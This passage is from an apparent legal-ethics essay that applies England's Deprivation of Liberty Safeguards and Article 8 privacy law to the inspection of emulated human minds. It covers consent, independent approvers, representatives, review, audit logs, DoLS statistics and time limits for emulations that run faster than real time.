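The reading would also not establish consent, because the Supreme Court asked whether a person expresses or shows acceptance of her situation, and a person does not communicate by being read in secret. Even an accurate reading would not show what she was content with. She might be enjoying some music and not know that the door was locked. As Burrows found with AR, a person can be content without understanding the arrangements.

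A reading can still be a reason to doubt her consent. If engineers looking for a fault found that she was miserable about the locked door, the operator could not go on treating her as willing. It is fair to count readings against her consent but not for it, because wrongly doubting her consent puts her through a review she did not need, while wrongly inferring it leaves her locked in with nobody checking.

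A harder problem arises if the operator edits the woman so that she loves the flat and never wants to leave. If she knows where she is, understands that the door is locked and says sincerely that she is happy, she meets the test for valid consent, read literally.

The closest comparison in the judgment is sedation. A person's compliance may carry less weight if she is taking sedatives that could suppress her objections. MEG took tranquillisers, but the judges noted that the drugs were not meant to stop her from forming a view and did not seem to do so. By the same reasoning, an edit aimed at the woman's opinion of the flat should cancel any resulting consent. Such an edit goes further than a sedative, since a sedated woman may object again when the drug wears off.

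The edit gives the woman no experience of the flat and no reason to like it, and it leaves her no chance of reaching the opposite view. A defender of the edit could point out that other people influence everyone's contentment, and that nobody treats a person's opinions as worthless because antidepressants have made her happier with her surroundings. Residents get used to care homes they hated at first, sometimes because the staff worked hard to win them over. But those residents have lived in the home and might have come to hate it more. The operator also needs the woman's consent for its own protection, so by making the edit it would be manufacturing evidence in its own favour.

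Edits made for another purpose are hard to judge. Suppose she had agreed, while well, to a treatment for depression, and after it she minded the locked door less. Her new attitude may be a sign of recovery, or the treatment may have dulled a reasonable wish to go out. Staff should compare it with what she said about the door before the treatment, and someone outside the company should try offering her an open door afterwards. If the lock had made her miserable, staff should have unlocked the door before treating her.

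Outsiders cannot tell whether the emulation formed a preference herself or the operator edited it in. If the operator can secretly edit her mind, any contentment she shows is therefore open to serious doubt. The operator could reduce that doubt by keeping a complete log of edits that outsiders can check and its own staff cannot alter. Without such a log, the safest course is to treat her as not having consented.

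### Privacy when nobody is confined

If staff unlock the door and she is free to go out, but they still want to inspect her, Article 5 no longer applies and only Article 8 protects her. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources* points out that the 2026 ruling put significantly more emphasis on Article 8 than *Cheshire West* did, so courts are likely to look more closely at what the article requires.

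In *Re PK & MK* (2026), Judge Burrows considered the case of twin sisters who needed close supervision. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports that he agreed with both sides that neither twin was deprived of her liberty. They were as much at home as possible for people with their needs, saw their family there, did not appear to object to the place and had each other. He then asked for written arguments on what Article 8 required.

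A barrister argued that the twins needed an independent safeguard because the local authority imposed the restrictions and was also the sole judge of whether they remained proportionate. She relied on *Nikolyan v Armenia* (2019), in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8. Under Armenian law, a man had lost all legal capacity on the basis of an outdated psychiatric assessment, without adequate reviews or protection against conflicts of interest.

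Burrows rejected the part of the argument that called for somebody independent of the state. Nobody had completely removed the twins' legal capacity, and he thought English law largely met the concerns in the Armenian case. Under the Act and the Care Act 2014, councils must involve people in planning their care, keep the plans under review and look into suspected abuse or neglect. But he noted that in the Haringey case the Court of Appeal had stressed independent safeguards within this system, particularly an advocate for a person who has no suitable relative.

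Burrows had dealt with AR's privacy in a similar way. AR's council had agreed to fund an advocate for 12 months. He decided not to order a court review, because the council, the family and the advocate could return to court if they disagreed about AR's care.

These decisions trust councils a good deal, and the barrister's objection has some force even for people, but it is much stronger for an emulation. Burrows could do without an additional check because a system of duties already protected the twins. None of those duties would apply to the woman in the flat. Her operator would write the plan, carry out the inspection and decide whether it had gone too far, and no council or court would oversee the operator. In that respect she would be closer to the man in Armenia.

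Carers can watch what the twins do but cannot read their thoughts, as someone inspecting an emulation might. The case for an independent check on an inspection should therefore depend on how much the inspection would reveal, whether or not the emulation is confined. A prompt report to somebody outside the company might be enough for a brief look at one speech signal, but a full readout should need that person's agreement beforehand.

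## Independent approval, representation and review

A full readout should need outside agreement, and DoLS, under which councils approve confinement, offers a model. Carers don't need that approval merely to watch someone, so applying the model to inspections would set a stricter rule for operators than the law sets for a care home with a camera. That is reasonable for a full readout, which exposes far more than a camera does.

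### From request to permission

Under Schedule A1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a hospital or care home must request a "standard authorisation" if somebody appears to be confined there, or is likely to be within 28 days, and will probably meet all the conditions for approval. A care home normally sends the request to the council for the area where the person lives, and keeps a written record of its reasons. This is meant to stop confinement from starting without a proper decision, which is how the filming of David started.

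The *Mental Capacity (Deprivation of Liberty: Standard Authorisations, Assessments and Ordinary Residence) Regulations 2008* list what a care home's request for authorisation must contain. Much of the list would suit an emulation, including the purpose, any special communication needs, any advance refusal of treatment and the people to consult. The operator should also write down which regions it wants to read, for how long and who would see the results.

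Anyone who suspects that a care home is confining someone without approval can tell the home to apply for it. If the home does not apply within a reasonable time, they can go to the council, which must normally send someone to investigate and report within seven days. This safeguard depends on someone noticing the confinement, as a visitor might notice a locked door. Nobody can see an inspection of an emulation, so the safeguard would work for emulations only if the operator had to notify an outside body of every reading.

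After a request, the council arranges six assessments. The counterparts in the table are my own suggestions.

| What the assessors check | Mistake it guards against | Counterpart for an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Age: she is at least 18 | Using an adult procedure on a child | Whether she is an emulation of an adult, a child or an animal |
| Mental health: she has a mental disorder | Confining someone who is merely odd or inconvenient | Evidence of a disorder or fault, beyond her dependence on a computer |
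| Mental capacity: she cannot decide about staying there for care | Overruling someone who can decide | The same test, applied to the inspection |
| Best interests: confinement is good for her, necessary to prevent harm and proportionate | Confining her for convenience or from excessive caution | The same test, with evidence that the reading would work and gentler methods would not |
| Eligibility: the Act is the right power to use, rather than mental health law | Choosing whichever power is easiest | Whether the real purpose is care, research or security |
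| No refusals: no valid advance decision, attorney or deputy stands in the way | Ignoring a decision that she, or someone with authority, has already made | Any instruction she left with someone outside the company |

The council must approve the confinement if all six results are positive and refuse if any is negative. It therefore cannot let a strong medical case override a valid refusal, or reject a sound request because it dislikes the home.

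The same person may not assess both mental health and best interests, so each case needs at least two assessors. The mental health assessor must be a doctor, who also considers how confinement is likely to affect the person's mental health. The best-interests assessor is a social worker, nurse, occupational therapist, psychologist or approved mental health professional with special training. An emulation would need one assessor who understands the model and another who understands people. Somebody should also consider how learning about the inspection might affect the emulation.

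The best-interests assessor sets a maximum period for the authorisation of up to a year, which the council may shorten. This prevents a permission from continuing after the reasons for it no longer apply. The council can also attach conditions, and the authorisation does not protect staff who break them. An operator's approver might require, as a condition, that a program report only the location of a fault and delete everything else.

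When a home cannot wait for approval, it may approve the confinement itself for up to seven days, and the council may extend this once, by up to seven more, for exceptional reasons. An operator could have a similar power to run the brief check for coma, seizure or blocked speech, provided it told the approver immediately. It should not be able to approve a full readout itself.

### The operator's conflict of interest

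The woman's operator would employ the engineers who read her and pay for any treatment she turned out to need, so it should not also approve the reading.

A milder version of this conflict arises under DoLS when a council runs a care home and also approves confinement there, which the Act permits. Under the 2008 assessment regulations, the best-interests assessor may not then be an employee of the council or provide services to it. In every case, the best-interests assessor must have no part in the person's care. The regulations also exclude the person's relatives and the relatives of anyone with a financial interest in the person's care. If the home is private, its directors, partners and anyone holding at least a tenth of its shares may not act as assessors.

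These rules would be too weak for an operator. An engineer with 9% of its shares would pass the shareholding test, and so might a consultant who hoped for its next contract. A council is also a public body that answers to voters and judges. The approver should therefore be a separate organisation, and its assessors should have no financial stake of any size. The operator could pay into a fund for the assessors' fees without choosing who receives the money.

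Chomanski's preference for competing institutions suggests having several approvers. That could protect emulations from one lazy or captured regulator, but operators would be tempted to pick the most lenient approver. The woman or her representative should therefore choose the approver, preferably before anyone proposes an inspection.

Knowledge of her particular model may be the hardest expertise to find outside the company. If only the operator's engineers understand it, an independent assessor can do little more than repeat what they say. The operator should have to give the approver its documentation and let the approver test any detector on data from volunteers.

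Outside assessors could also add to the intrusion. Under DoLS, they may examine and copy health and social care records they consider relevant. An emulation's assessors should work from the request, the care notes and conversations with her and her friends, and should not read her neural states as well.

### Someone to speak for her

The council must appoint a representative for the person as soon as practicable after it approves her confinement, because she might otherwise be unable to use her rights. The representative keeps in touch with her, supports her and acts for her in matters connected with the confinement.

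The *Mental Capacity (Deprivation of Liberty: Appointment of Relevant Person's Representative) Regulations 2008* let the woman in the flat choose a relative, friend or carer as her representative if she has the capacity to make that choice. She may well have it, since she may know which friend she trusts. If she did not, an attorney or deputy with the authority to do so might choose for her. Otherwise the best-interests assessor could choose, but could not select anyone she objects to. As a last resort, the council can appoint and pay a professional.

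A care home's employees and contractors cannot serve as a resident's representative, nor can anyone with a financial interest in the home. By analogy, the junior employee who plays cards with the emulated woman could not represent her. The rule would allow another emulation on the same computers to do so, even though the operator could switch him off too. An emulation who represents her should therefore run on a different company's machines.

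He would also need to run at her speed, so that he could talk to her every day of her life. A delay of a twentieth of a second on the line would feel like five seconds to them both, which is irritating but bearable.

The council can dismiss a representative who does not keep in sufficient contact, and the Act allows regulations that require the home to monitor this. An emulation's operator should not do this monitoring, because it could get rid of an awkward representative by blocking his contact with the emulation and then reporting that he had not tried to make any.

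DoLS also uses independent mental capacity advocates, whom *DOLS A guide for primary care trusts and local authorities* distinguishes from ordinary advocacy services. These advocates support and represent people who lack capacity to make specific decisions, in circumstances the law defines. They can put a person's case to the assessors before the assessors decide, or ask for a review when the person has no representative.

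Early help from a representative or advocate matters more for an inspection than for confinement. A person will usually still be confined when her representative starts, but engineers could finish a full readout of an emulation before anyone had appointed its representative. An emulation should therefore have a representative or advocate before the approver considers the inspection request.

### Stopping an inspection

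Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the council may review an authorisation at any time to check that it is still justified, and must do so if the person, her representative or the home asks. The home must request a review if one of the six conditions no longer seems to hold or the reasons it holds have changed. If a review assessment is negative, the council must end the authorisation immediately.

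The Court of Protection can correct a decision that was wrong from the start. Under section 21A of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, it can decide whether the person meets the conditions for authorisation and whether the authorisation's period, purpose and terms are right. It can change or end the authorisation, or direct the council to do so. It can also end an urgent authorisation that the home gave itself.

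Most people in care could not pay for such a case. Mental Health Law Online's *Community Legal Service (Financial) (Amendment) Regulations 2009* (2009) records that from April 2009 the confined person and her representative could get legal representation for these challenges without a means test. An emulation may have no money, so the operator should pay into a legal fund that the operator does not control. The emulation also has no standing in court, so the operator could sign a contract that lets an independent charity sue if the operator breaks the rules.

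A court can release a confined person, but it can't make engineers forget what they have read in an emulation's mind. Ordering them to delete their files helps only a little if they already know, for example, why the emulated person's marriage ended. For a single reading, approval beforehand therefore protects her much better than a later appeal. Review and appeal are more useful for ongoing monitoring.

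Her representative should also be able to stop a reading at once, without first proving that it is wrong. DoLS rightly gives a representative no such power over confinement, since unlocking a door could let a confused man walk into traffic. Stopping an inspection is usually safer because the engineers can start again later. If stopping might interrupt an urgent repair, an on-call assessor could decide within minutes whether to resume, though even ten minutes would be nearly 17 hours for her.

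### Who checks the inspectors

Under DoLS, the home records its requests, the assessors record their findings, and the council's authorisation has to state the purpose, the period, any conditions and why the person meets each requirement. The person and their representative get copies. These records make it harder to invent a justification afterwards.

Written records are less reliable when the people under suspicion keep them, as the care home's logs in the Northern Ireland case showed. For an emulation, a program should log who took each reading, which values it covered and which permission allowed it. Someone outside the company should hold the log. The log should not contain the values themselves, or it would become a second readout.

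The operator might still avoid the log by reading one of her backups on another machine. The company and the approver could encrypt each backup so that neither could open it alone. Her running state is harder to protect, because the computer must read it to run her. Some processors can encrypt their working memory, but attackers have broken such protections before. Outside inspectors would therefore need to visit the operator's sites and count its machines.

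The Act similarly allows regulations to require outside bodies to monitor DoLS in England and to let them visit care homes, interview residents and inspect records. In Wales, two inspectorates report on the safeguards. An inspectorate for emulations should also examine the approvers, including how long they take and whether they ever refuse. It would have to publish its findings, because emulations could not vote out a minister who ignored the findings.

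### How DoLS performs in practice

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports that councils received 364,900 applications from care homes and hospitals in the year to March 2025, 9.8% more than the year before. Councils completed 353,935 applications and had 118,850 waiting at the end of the year. They closed 50.3% of the completed applications without an assessment. Some of the people concerned had presumably died, moved or gone home.

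An urgent authorisation lets a home or hospital approve its own confinement of a person, and is meant for cases that cannot wait. Homes and hospitals attached one to 58% of applications. An emulation's operator with a similar power might also come to use it routinely.

Under the 2008 assessment regulations, assessors have 21 days to finish if there is no urgent authorisation. Councils completed only 21.1% of these standard applications in time. Across all completed applications, including urgent ones, the mean time was 126 days, down from 144 the year before. Local Government Lawyer's *Applications for Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards in England continue to rise* gives earlier on-time rates of 24% for 2020–21 and 20% for 2021–22.

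People usually remain confined while a decision is overdue. Healthcare Inspectorate Wales reports that, because of delays, many people in Wales are confined without the legal safeguards meant to protect them.

These numbers may change a good deal now that the Supreme Court has narrowed what counts as confinement. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the year to March 2026, so its data also end before the June ruling.

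### What a high approval rate can show

Councils granted 97.5% of the applications that assessors took through the full process in 2024–25. This figure does not establish that the assessors approve almost anything.

Homes are supposed to apply only when they think a person is likely to qualify, so if they choose well, the approval rate should be high. An assessor may also persuade a home to drop a restriction or accept a condition before the council approves the rest. That case counts as an approval, even though the assessment left the person better off.

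The approval rate also depends on which applications one counts. The 155,690 approvals were 97.5% of fully assessed applications but 44% of all completed ones. SCIE, a charity that advises on social care, gives 76,530 approvals for 2015–16, or 73% of completed applications. The later total includes many applications that councils closed without an assessment, so the fall from 73% to 44% does not mean that assessors became stricter.

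Another 16,130 applications ended after a partial assessment. Councils may stop as soon as one result is negative, so some of these may have been refusals in practice. Even if all of them were, the approval rate would still be about 89%.

We can't tell how many approvals were mistaken without knowing how many applications deserved approval. Councils approve 975 of every 1,000 fully assessed applications. If only 900 deserved approval (an invented figure), at least 75 of those approvals would be wrong. If 975 deserved it, the assessors may have made no mistakes.

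A second team could check an emulation's approver by reassessing a sample of its cases without knowing the first result. The inspectorate could also submit fictional requests that should be refused, such as one that described product research as care, and count how many were approved. The refusal rate alone would be easy to manipulate, since an operator could submit a few hopeless requests to make a friendly approver look strict.

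### The planned replacement

The *Mental Capacity (Amendment) Act 2019* is meant to replace DoLS with the Liberty Protection Safeguards, which the government intended to introduce by 2022. The scheme is still not in force, and the official text of the Act marks the court's powers under it as "Prospective". According to Care Inspectorate Wales' *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards*, published in March 2026, two government departments planned to open a consultation on the scheme in the first half of that year.

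The replacement would cover people from the age of 16, instead of 18. Under the amended *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, it would also apply to arrangements for a person's care or treatment generally, while a DoLS authorisation covers one named hospital or care home.

Approving arrangements instead of a building would suit emulations better, because an operator can move an emulation to another data centre in minutes. The permission should name the emulation and describe exactly what the engineers may do, wherever she runs. It should not cover copies of her.

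### Time limits for an emulation that runs faster

All these time limits are set for a person who lives at the same speed as the officials. For a person who runs 100 times faster, the table's middle column gives the time she would live through if the limit ran on the officials' calendar, and the last column gives the time officials would have if it ran on her clock.

| Period | Time she would live through | Office time if her clock counts |
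|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, between staff checks like David's | 50 hours | 18 seconds |
| 7 days, for an urgent authorisation | 1.9 years | 1.7 hours |
| 21 days, to complete standard assessments | 5.7 years | 5 hours |
| 126 days, the mean time in England | 34.5 years | 30 hours |
| 12 months, the longest authorisation | 100 years | 3.7 days |

A lawful authorisation timed by the office calendar could last for the rest of a normal human life. Under DoLS, councils can also reuse most assessments for up to 12 months if nothing suggests they are out of date. An assessment eleven months old would describe the woman as she was nearly 92 years earlier in her own time.

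Setting every limit in her time would solve this, but it would take many staff. Assessors would need to finish a standard case in five hours, including at night, and renew a continuing permission about 100 times a year. At that rate, about 1,600 emulations under continuous monitoring would need as many full assessments a year as councils in England completed in 2024–25. Emulated assessors running at her speed could do the work more easily, provided they were independent of her operator. Limiting continuous monitoring to emulations who need it would also reduce the workload.

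The operator could instead slow her down while humans consider the case. Suppose the review takes *T* days of office time and she runs at *s* times normal speed, while her friends continue at 100. Then

her wait = *sT* days, and
the extra time her friends live through = (100 − *s*)*T* days.

If she ran at real time during a 21-day review, she would wait 21 days, and her friends would live through 5.7 years more than she did. If she ran at ten times that speed, she would wait 210 days, and they would live through about 5.2 years more. Her wait and the gap always add up to 100*T*, where *T* is the length of the review, so slowing her down shortens her wait but widens the gap by the same amount, and only a shorter review reduces the total.

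If she is in agony, slowing her may be worth the separation because she would suffer for less of her own time before help arrived. But if she is quietly unhappy and her friends visit every day, losing years with them could harm her more than waiting for help at her usual speed. Her representative should have a say. The operator should not decide alone, since a slower emulation probably costs less to run and the operator might delay speeding her up again.

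Automatic expiry covers cases where nobody makes a decision in time. A DoLS authorisation also expires, but its expiry does not physically unlock the care home's door. For an inspection, the approver could hold a digital key that stopped working after, say, ten minutes of office time. Engineers who needed longer would have to explain why.

Letting a key expire protects her privacy at some risk to her welfare. A key that expired halfway through a repair might leave her worse off, so the engineers should have to show beforehand that they can stop safely. If the key controlled a distress alarm and the approver took 126 days to renew it, she would go without the alarm for 34.5 years of her own time. When such a permission expires, staff should return to visits and to any checks she agreed to while she was well, and the approver should have to explain the delay to her representative.
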